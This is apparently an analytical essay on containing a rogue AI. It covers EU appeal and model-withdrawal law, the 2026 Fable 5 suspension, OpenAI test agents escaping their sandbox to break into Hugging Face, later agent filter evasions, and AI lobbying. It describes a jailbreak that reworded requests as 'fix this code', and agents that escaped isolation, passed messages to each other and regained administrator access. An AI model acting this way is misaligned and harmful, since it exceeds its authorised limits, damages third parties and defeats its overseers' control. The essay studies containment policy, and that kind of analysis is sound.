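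Automation also works best where violations are easy to recognise. According to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), automated systems carried out 81% of the 23.8 million removals of ordinary posts in the EU between January and June 2025. They made 99% of the removals for spam but only 11% of those for violence and incitement. Global Dating Insights, citing TikTok's own report, says that TikTok's systems dealt with 93.8% of violating content without human review in the second half of 2025, and that later checks confirmed 97.6% of those decisions. At that accuracy, a million suspensions would still include 24,000 mistakes.

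In the Digital Services Act's first two years, users appealed 165 million decisions about content or accounts through platforms' own systems, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). People with a good case are more likely to appeal, so the 30% is not an error rate for all decisions. Automattic's *Report Appeals* shows that the blogging site Tumblr approved 43% of appeals in the first half of 2025, rejected 39% and set aside 19% as duplicates. Excluding duplicates, slightly more than half succeeded.

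Outside review of suspensions barely works yet. Appeals Centre Europe, one certified body, began accepting disputes about suspended accounts in June 2025, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). By March 2026 it had received more than 14,000 requests, of which more than 5,000 fell within its scope. It had examined the relevant content and reached a decision in fewer than 150 of these, and it disagreed with the platform in 35% of those decisions.

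In nearly all the other suspension disputes, the platform did not supply the post that led to the suspension. Some platforms told the Centre that they couldn't find it. When a platform doesn't supply the post, the Centre makes a "default decision" in the user's favour, which doesn't oblige the platform to restore the account. Decisions took 65 days on average across all types of dispute. The Centre also refuses cases about impersonation and hacked accounts, and a rogue AI that takes over other people's accounts would produce many of both.

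The internal systems have problems too. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* describes the Commission's provisional finding that Meta had not given users a compliant way to challenge moderation decisions. The Act therefore restrains platforms less in practice than its text suggests, which harms wrongly suspended users.

### A million suspensions and 15 minutes each

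If a platform suspends one million accounts and a reviewer needs 15 minutes for each appeal, the total review time depends almost entirely on how many people appeal.

| Share who appeal | Appeals | Hours of review | Reviewers needed to finish in one 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20,000 | 5,000 | 125 |
| 30% | 300,000 | 75,000 | 1,875 |

A large platform could find 125 reviewers within a day, but finding 1,875 would take half of TikTok's moderators for the EU, or about a third of Meta's. TikTok had 3,738 in the first half of 2026, down from 6,354 in October 2024, and Meta has roughly 5,900, down from about 7,700 in March, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026). Both companies would have to take these people off other work, such as removing threats and fraud.

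Nobody knows what share of users would appeal after a mass suspension. Users appealed about 1% of platforms' decisions in the Act's first two years, according to a crude estimate that assumes platforms made decisions at their 2026 rate throughout. Most of those decisions concerned a single product listing. Someone who has lost their whole account, along with their photographs or their income, has much more reason to appeal.

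The review would cost little compared with the losses. At an assumed $40 an hour, 75,000 hours would cost $3 million, or $3 per suspended account, while each holder in the earlier example lost $2,000. The main constraint is finding enough trained people at short notice. Article 20 requires only "timely" handling, so a platform could lawfully take longer than a week, but 200 reviewers would need more than nine weeks to clear 300,000 appeals.

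A rogue AI could also appeal. It could write a convincing appeal in seconds at almost no cost, but a person would still have to check it. If the AI held 50,000 of the million accounts and appealed every suspension, reviewers would have another 12,500 hours of work. Their mistakes would matter more than the extra hours. If they wrongly restored 5% of the AI's accounts, it would get 2,500 back, and it might need only one to start spreading again.

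The DSA offers a partial defence. After a warning, a platform must stop processing complaints from anyone who frequently submits manifestly unfounded ones. But an AI with 50,000 identities could complain once under each. A refundable deposit would discourage this, but Article 20 requires complaints to be free. Cloud companies aren't bound by that article and could demand a deposit or a video call. Neither would settle who owned the account if the AI had hijacked it from a real customer, because both the customer and the AI would know the customer's details. The company would have to return the account to the customer without restoring the software that had been running in it.

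### Orders to restrict or withdraw a model

Governments can also order a provider to act, as the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models showed. In the EU, the main such power comes from Article 93 of the AI Act, which applies from 2 August 2026 according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*. The official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93* lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it "where necessary and appropriate". Although the article calls this a request, a provider that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

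The Commission can also ask for measures to reduce a risk while the model stays available, but only after an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk to the EU. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 92* allows it to appoint independent experts and demand access to the model for this evaluation. Before requesting any measure, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider and make the provider's promises binding. The dialogue is optional, so a provider can't delay a withdrawal by asking for one.

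A model provider has a right to be heard. *Article 94* of the European Union's AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives providers the procedural rights that manufacturers have under *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019). Authorities must state the exact grounds for a measure and normally give the company at least 10 working days to respond before they impose it. If the matter is too urgent to wait, as it would be with an AI that copies itself within an hour, the authorities can act first, but they must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

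In August, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) added a faster procedure. Before opening proceedings for a fine, the Commission may order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. It needs only to find that the evidence points at first sight (prima facie) to a breach of the AI Act. A provider facing a fine gets more protection, with access to the Commission's file and at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings.

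The faster route might still fail when a rogue AI escapes from a careful company. If criminals stole the model despite good security, the Commission might struggle to identify a breach, although it could argue that the theft itself suggests inadequate protection. Both powers are also directed at providers. Withdrawing a model from sale stops lawful use by customers but doesn't stop copies already running on hijacked machines.

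The provider also holds the right to a hearing, while firms that built products on the model have no equivalent right to speak before they lose access to it. This favours a single large company with a great deal at stake, the kind of party Olson expected to be influential. A hospital or small business that depends on the model has to hope that the provider's interests match its own.

### Whether review slows containment

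Someone who fears too weak a response could object to nearly all of this. Review takes skilled staff away from hunting the AI and gives the AI a way to regain accounts. It also makes the losses more visible, because each wrongly suspended customer becomes a recorded case. The Commission presented the 50 million reversals as an achievement of the DSA, but no comparable figure exists for the harm that platforms' correct decisions prevented. A manager who expects to be judged on reversals might suspend fewer accounts.

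That last effect is plausible, but nobody has measured it. Contrary to the more direct claim, companies can in most cases act without waiting for a review. European companies can suspend accounts and give notice the same day, American contracts commonly allow the same, and the Commission can withdraw a model before hearing its provider if the case is urgent. The law can slow containment when officials are unsure whether a case is urgent enough, because they might choose the ordinary 10-day hearing to guard against a later court challenge.

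Review can even make a large suspension easier to justify, because it reduces the containment cost. In the example of the 100,000 cloud accounts, each holder's $2,000 loss might build up at $100 a day over 20 days. If reviewers then restored half of the accounts after five days, 50,000 holders would each avoid losing $1,500, and the total cost would fall from $200 million to $125 million.

Some of the restored accounts might contain the AI, and restoring them by mistake would reduce r, the share of harm averted. In that example, the probability of serious harm multiplied by its size (p × H) was $1 billion, so each percentage point lost from r would add $10 million in expected harm. Review would be worthwhile as long as it reduced r, initially 60%, by less than 7.5 percentage points. If the AI could rebuild its whole population from one restored account, r might fall much further. The company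 could lower this risk by restoring customers' data first and their ability to run software later.

The claim that fair review sustains public consent has some support from research on policing and courts. The psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed 1,575 people in Chicago in the 1980s and found that those who thought the authorities treated people fairly were more willing to obey the law. The survey can't establish that fairness caused the obedience. Customers of a cloud company might also care more about getting their accounts back than about how politely the company handled them.

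Consent would matter most in a long suspension, or in a second one after the AI returned. Customers who had waited nine weeks for an answer the first time would have good reason to oppose another suspension, even a clearly justified one. A company could prepare by training reserve reviewers and verifying business customers in advance, so that hospitals and other critical users could recover their accounts on the first day.

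## What happened when AI systems were withdrawn or paused

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. Officials were worried about people misusing the models, neither of which had gone rogue. But the government still imposed visible losses to prevent harm that might never have happened. A month later, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face. That was much closer to a rogue AI incident, and OpenAI paused some of its training afterwards.

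### An order about foreigners that reached everyone

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying system, which Anthropic says can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 went only to approved organisations that use it for defence, while Fable 5 went to the public with automated filters that block requests resembling hacking. Within days, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak for Fable 5, meaning a way of prompting it so that its safeguards fail.

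Amazon's chief executive reportedly raised the flaw with senior officials on Thursday 11 June (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the government, which had never mentioned a national security threat before, then gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw Fable 5. The formal order arrived at 5:21 on Friday afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

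The order required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person could use either model, wherever that person lived. This included its own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company disabled the models for all users because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

Better identity checks would have solved only part of the problem. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, points out that the restriction could also reach American customers' foreign staff and software that sends requests to the model automatically. An American firm would have had to check its employees and systems before it could safely use Fable 5 again.

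The government used export-control law in a way it never had before. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had published three opinions since 2009 saying that remote use of software is not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to change this. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, later told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the order because this kind of letter did not require review.

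### What the jailbreak could do

Whether the order prevented any harm depends mainly on what the jailbreak offered an attacker, which Anthropic says was almost nothing. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, because the order had switched off its flagship product while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. But it named the models it used for comparison. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities that Amazon's researchers had obtained from Fable 5. The researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one vulnerability, and every other model Anthropic tested could do that too.

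The security expert Katie Moussouris describes the researchers' method in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. They used published code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". In several manual steps, they then turned its output into scripts that test whether a repair works. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work.

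Anthropic had given Moussouris the report and asked for her opinion, so she is not fully independent, although she also sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Dozens of other experts signed an open letter against the order, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Moussouris wrote that her colleagues had not read the report, so their signatures add little evidence about its contents.

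If Anthropic and Moussouris are right, the order averted almost no harm from this flaw, because an attacker who lost Fable 5 could have used another model. The share of harm averted (r) would then be close to zero, so even a very large possible harm would not justify the cost.

Officials described a much more serious flaw. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. This contradicts Anthropic's account, unless the officials had seen results that Anthropic had not. Kessler told the committee that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, but S&P Global's report of the hearing includes none of that evaluation's findings.

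Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that officials suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. The claim rests on one unnamed source, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised it.

The White House and Anthropic also disagree about whether a milder measure was available. The president's adviser David Sacks said that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* cites a Politico report in which a senior official called the controls "a last resort". A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had received no details and had never refused to fix anything.

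Anthropic's comparison covered only what the report demonstrated, so it doesn't answer every argument for the order. A jailbreak found so quickly could be a sign of worse ones to come, and Anthropic itself thinks someone will probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. An official also told Axios that the models had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). If a worse jailbreak was likely in those weeks, a temporary withdrawal could have prevented real harm even though the known flaw was minor.

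### Who lost, and how the order ended

When Fable 5 was recalled after three days on the market, Anthropic objected that a narrow flaw did not justify recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That figure seems to count everyone who could have used the model. Far fewer people had probably come to depend on it in three days, and they could still use Anthropic's older models.

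The most visible loser was Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada. Bloomberg's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reported that Legion sued the government on 23 June, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential". Legion argued that it could never recover the competitive position it lost while Fable 5 was unavailable, but its competitors had lost access to the model too.

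A British member of parliament said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using the model. Moussouris thought that defenders of computer systems suffered most, because they lost a good tool for finding and repairing flaws. This harm from containment is as hard to observe as the harm containment averts, because nobody can identify the break-ins that better repairs would have stopped.

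On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters saw the government's letter, which recorded Anthropic's promises to work on security protocols for current and future models and to report malicious activity. The Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the controls. Anthropic also offered to let officials test future models before release.

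Anthropic trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also stops harmless requests more often during routine programming and passes them to an older model. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that users complained about more restricted coding and blocked answers to basic biology questions. Some drawbacks of containment therefore continued after the model came back. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would make the model worse at defensive work, and these complaints suggest she was at least partly right.

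The official reason for ending the controls was that the risk had fallen. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the Commerce Secretary citing a new evaluation of the danger that the models would reach hostile users. Some journalists attributed the reversal to industry criticism and the fear that foreign rivals would catch up, but The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* cautions that this was their own analysis. According to the pessimistic argument, controls are reversed quickly when the losers are vocal, but a quick reversal would also be expected once a company has repaired a flaw.

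The government treated OpenAI's next models more gently. At its request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Everyone else had to wait, but nobody lost a service they were already using.

### From first alert to containment at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran them as agents in an isolated environment and switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to get software only through Artifactory, a package store inside OpenAI's research network. They used flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet, and guessed that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, might have the answers to their test.

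According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face counted "tens of thousands of automated actions" (Fortune, *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, 2026). The dates below come from OpenAI's report.

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert showed agents scanning the research network | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
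| 5 July | Staff found that someone had taken administrator control of Artifactory | Took it offline, closed the known gaps and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 8–9 July | Agents reached the internet through other flaws | Nothing |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | Asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
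| 19 July | An alert showed agents attacking OpenAI's own systems | Began to investigate |
| 20 July | Evidence linked the agents to Hugging Face | Told Hugging Face, blocked the test and cut off outside network access |
| 23–25 July | The investigation continued | Shut down the model family and stopped training the main model involved |

OpenAI noticed suspicious activity eight days after the intrusion began and started containment on the ninth day. By then the intrusion had been over for a week. The alert of 19 July was about a different attack, and OpenAI connected it to the intrusion only after finding Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. If the agents had tried to copy themselves elsewhere, they would have had plenty of time, since copying took only hours in Air and colleagues' experiment.

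The missed chances in June and early July look like under-response, but visible costs don't explain them. Stopping an internal test would not have disconnected a hospital or angered customers. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incidents did not grasp the significance of the messages agents were leaving for one another in Artifactory. Staff may also have been reluctant to delay research, which a company has little reason to admit. Either way, a fair weighing would have favoured a longer stop on 5 July, because staff already knew that Artifactory was compromised and a few more days without tests would not have harmed outsiders.

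Containment was also incomplete at first. On 19 July, agents running a different model found secret keys that earlier agents had left in a readable part of Artifactory and used them to regain administrator control. OpenAI reported that the model family was shut down by 23 July, but then found one more version running on its own computers and shut it down on 29 July. Finding every copy on other people's computers would be much harder.

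OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data or its products. Hugging Face bore the visible harm, and its chief executive asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing power to build defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*.

### The pauses of August and September

After stopping the models involved in the breach, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had also paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It paused the reinforcement learning meant to prepare models for release, in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. The company still began releasing its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, so customers probably did not wait much longer than they would have otherwise.

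On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it reported halting external cybersecurity evaluations and pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks. Halting evaluations can have an unseen downside, because the company then learns less about what its models can do.

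The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had said it would pause all other tool-based training, evaluation and operation of its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

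Three days later, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

The main visible loser from each pause was the company that ordered it. People who would have used GPT-6.1 Astra in October also lost something, but they can't say how much, just as patients can't when a regulator holds back a drug. The companies also had a commercial reason for caution. Thomas and colleagues reported that both had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. Another break-in could have harmed them more than losing a few weeks of training.

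### Too weak, too strong or neither

| Case | Trigger | Speed | Visible losers | Evidence of averted harm | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suspended | Amazon's jailbreak | About a day after the reported warning | Users, firms that had built on the models, Anthropic | Disputed; weaker models could do what the jailbreak demonstrated | Controls lifted after 18 days |
| OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face breach | Attack on OpenAI's own systems | Nine days after the intrusion began | None among OpenAI's customers | Good: agents were still attacking OpenAI's systems | Work restarts case by case, with restrictions |
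| OpenAI's August training pause | Hugging Face breach | Within a month of containment | OpenAI | No public estimate | After two weeks; largest run on 28 August |
| Anthropic's halted evaluations | Break-ins during its own tests | Months after the earliest tests involved | Anthropic | No public estimate | Riskier training paused for several weeks |
| OpenAI's September pause | Agent evaded a network filter | Within five days | OpenAI | No public estimate | Depends on new safeguards |
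| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | Internal safety tests | Before release | OpenAI | Test results, but no public estimate | None reported by early October |

In each of these cases, a company could stop the AI by switching off access or computers that the company controlled, without having to persuade anyone else to bear the loss. None of the cases involved removing an established rogue AI population.

On the public evidence, the Fable 5 order was probably an overreaction. It stopped every foreign user from using the model for any purpose because of a flaw that seems to have offered attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. The government's unpublished evaluation could change this judgement. But even if the order was justified, it counts against the premise that officials respond mainly to visible losses, because they acted very quickly without a known victim, even though many people would obviously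 lose out.

Officials may have found those losses unusually easy to accept. The Pentagon was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, and Senator Mark Warner questioned whether the order was based on objective security concerns. Sacks denied any connection to the dispute. Secrecy may also have made it easier to act. In Fishman and Klunover's model, a leader is more willing to act when people are unlikely to find out whether the danger was real. Outsiders cannot check an evaluation they have not seen. A government might therefore act quickly against a rogue AI if the evidence is secret and the main loser is an unpopular company, but hesitate if the losers are hospitals.

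OpenAI responded much more strongly to the Hugging Face breach once the victim was identified. In June, staff let a suspicious test continue. Within a week of linking the agents to Hugging Face, OpenAI had shut down a whole family of models. This is consistent with visible harm driving decisions, but by then OpenAI also knew far more about what its agents could do, and that alone could justify the change.

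The later pauses don't clearly show that the companies did too little or too much, because outsiders can't estimate what the pauses prevented. The incident of 20 September gives some reason to think OpenAI resumed training too early in August. But one agent questioning a chatbot is a minor event, and it could also have happened after a sensible pause. The number of attempted escapes per thousand training runs, before and after each pause, would be better evidence.

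## Industry lobbying and its limits

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily paused some of their work in August and September. A law could require such pauses, or at least require companies to be able to shut a model down, and AI companies have spent heavily to influence legislation. According to the pessimistic argument, organised interests that would lose from containment will oppose it. Some companies have, but others have asked for regulation, and the industry's lobbying doesn't always succeed.

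### What the companies spend

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia each spent more on lobbying the US federal government between July and September 2026 than in any earlier quarter. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) gives $2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI, a total of $5.79 million. A watchdog group put the total at $7.5 million, and Infobae attributes the difference to different accounting methods. Anthropic spent at least $50,000 in the same quarter of 2023, the year it first registered to lobby, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023).

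These sums are not large for Washington. Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*. AI lobbying by all companies reached $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026).

Some of this lobbying directly concerns containment. Rules for releasing new models became a main subject after the government's order against Fable 5 in June, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). OpenAI's latest filing lists safety oversight and antitrust protection for companies that share information. Such protection could help containment, because competitors who agree to pause together might otherwise break competition law. But companies have to disclose only the subject of their lobbying, so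 the filings don't show which provisions they supported or opposed, as Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out.

AI companies and their investors have put far more money into elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that generally opposes AI regulation, has $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. A rival network, Public First, supports more government oversight and has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions of that to a nonprofit in the network on condition that it not spend the money on elections.

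The two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million for or against one congressional candidate, Alex Bores. That is more than the $15.4 million that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together declared in federal lobbying in the first nine months of the year. As a state legislator, Bores had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. As it stood in late 2025, the bill would have required AI companies to publish safety plans and disclose major incidents, and would have banned the release of "high-risk models", according to *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025).

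By the time Bores lost in June, New York had enacted a version of his bill. The law takes effect in January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026). His defeat might still discourage other politicians from sponsoring similar laws, even if the money didn't cause it.

The committees then became much more cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and had $34 million left, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Observers told Sledge that the industry had realised how unpopular AI had become. This fits Olson's view that an industry has less power over questions that divide a whole country.

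In the EU, the 23 largest technology companies and associations declared lobbying budgets totalling €73 million a year as of May 2026, 58% more than in 2020. LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) lists Meta at over €10 million, Amazon at €9 million, Apple at €8 million and Microsoft at €7 million. Companies report these figures themselves, and LobbyControl, which campaigns against corporate influence, suspects some are too low and others implausibly high.

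LobbyControl argues that the Digital Omnibus, a package that loosens EU technology rules, closely follows the industry's demands. The package postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). But the European Commission's power to have a general-purpose model withdrawn still took effect in August 2026, and the Commission added a faster procedure the same month. Heavy lobbying evidently didn't stop the EU from gaining stronger containment powers.

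### How SB 1047 changed

Successive drafts of a law can show a company's influence better than its spending does. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener covering models that cost more than $100 million to train, is unusually well documented. The June draft appears in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The draft required a developer, before training such a model, to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" and to write down when it would do so. It also required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train such a model, and to be able to shut down the machines used for the training.

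| Provision | June 2024 draft | Documented request | After the August amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's ability to shut down | Required for copies it controls | California Chamber of Commerce: objected to liability for copies outside its control | Kept |
| Court orders | Could require shutdown or deletion of a model | Anthropic: secure storage instead of deletion | Bill no longer mentioned either |
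| Checks on cloud customers | Required | Anthropic: remove | Kept |
| Reporting of safety incidents | Within 72 hours | Anthropic: 15 days | Still 72 hours |
| Outside audits | Required from 2028 | Anthropic: concerned about enforcement through audits | Kept, with binding rules for auditors |
| New state regulator | Created | Anthropic: abolish | Abolished, with its main tasks moved to an existing agency |

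The Chamber of Commerce feared that the shutdown duty would stop developers from publishing models for anyone to download. The committee responded by limiting the duty to copies under the developer's control. This would have exempted copies that a rogue AI had installed on hijacked servers, but the developer couldn't have shut those down anyway.

Anthropic's main request could have weakened the bill more. Anthropic (2024) told legislators that private companies lack adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks. But it opposed most penalties before any harm had occurred, because nobody yet knew which precautions worked. It wanted companies to write their own safety plans and to share liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe. Such liability works badly against a rogue AI population, because damages can't remove an established one and might exceed what the company can pay. Anthropic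 did accept that the state could act before any harm occurred if a catastrophic risk was imminent.

The August amendments made some of the changes Anthropic wanted. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains that developers would face civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. Courts could still order a company to stop doing something dangerous, but the bill no longer named shutdown as a remedy, a change Anthropic's July letter had not requested. According to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*, Wiener said he had accepted a number of "very reasonable" amendments from Anthropic but not all of them. His statement is much better evidence of influence than any spending total.

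Anthropic then wrote that the bill could meaningfully help prevent serious risks, but still objected to parts of it. OpenAI argued that it would "stifle innovation and push talent out of California", according to Linklaters' *A delicate balance*.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He said that regulating only the largest models might hold back innovation and could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous (Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* quotes his message). Nobody can tell how much the companies' opposition contributed to the veto. But the state Senate had passed an earlier version by 32 votes to 1, so opponents who had failed to persuade the legislature needed to persuade only the governor.

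### The law that passed instead

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, but it does not require them to be able to shut a model down. Developers normally have 15 days to report an incident, the period Anthropic had requested for SB 1047, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An earlier draft would also have required outside audits from 2030. Legislators removed that section shortly before Anthropic endorsed the bill, and it is unclear who asked them to.

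The law is therefore closer to what Anthropic wanted in 2024 than SB 1047 ever was. That doesn't prove Anthropic's lobbying produced it. In its endorsement, Anthropic welcomed disclosure in place of "prescriptive technical mandates", but it attributed this approach to a group of academics and industry experts whom Newsom had asked for advice.

The longer deadline could matter. OpenAI's staff discovered on 5 July 2026 that someone had taken control of Artifactory. If this had been a reportable incident, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 8 July, three days before the agents began breaking into Hugging Face. A 15-day deadline would have expired on 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended. An early report might still have achieved little, because OpenAI's staff had not understood what the agents were doing.

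### Companies that ask for rules

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety campaign group, told Infobae that all the money was on the side of no regulation and no accountability. Anthropic's $40 million for Public First contradicts this, as do several of AI companies' public positions. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Three days later, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators, Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same, and Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right.

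AI companies have also supported two California bills on independent oversight. AB 1405 would make AI auditors register with the state and follow rules of conduct. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let state-approved private bodies certify models, and would have given developers of certified models some protection from lawsuits. That protection could make the bill attractive even to a company with little interest in safety.

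Support for national rules can be self-interested too. An organisation affiliated with Leading the Future announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a single federal law that would override state laws, according to Lau and colleagues. A weak federal law could leave companies with fewer duties than they have now. AI companies have so far failed to persuade Congress to ban state regulation, according to Fakti's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US*. Companies may also welcome rules that they already follow. Anthropic told California that safety plans like its own were a reasonable burden for any company able to spend $100 million on training a model. Competitors without such plans would have had to adopt them.

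Companies have been less willing to bind themselves. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (Semafor, 2026, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google, Meta and xAI signed an accord at the White House, promising internal controls, board supervision and outside audits. President Trump called it "morally binding", according to Infobae, but no one can enforce it in court.

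The calls for regulation may have been sincere. A company that pauses alone loses customers to competitors that don't, so it might support a rule that binds everyone and still refuse to bind only itself. That is a reason to trust voluntary promises less than support for enforceable laws, although the pauses of August and September were voluntary.

### Who loses what in a shutdown

The firms involved have different interests, so the industry would probably not take a single position on any one containment measure. The table is inferred from how these businesses make money.

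| Firm | What it could lose | What it could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Revenue, and the model itself if a court orders deletion | Less liability for further harm |
| Cloud host | Fees from suspended accounts, and customers who leave | Fewer unpaid bills from accounts opened with stolen cards |
| Open-weight publisher, which lets anyone download its models | Freedom to publish its next model | Less blame for what its existing models do |
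| Customer | Work that depends on the AI | A small share of the public's protection |
| Competing developer | Little, unless officials use the same power against it | Customers of the withdrawn model |

A developer has a strong interest in stopping copies of its model that it doesn't control, because they bring in no revenue and could expose it to lawsuits. It has more to lose if containment also means withdrawing the version it sells. In its letter on SB 1047, Anthropic called deletion an extreme remedy because it could destroy an asset that had taken enormous time and money to create.

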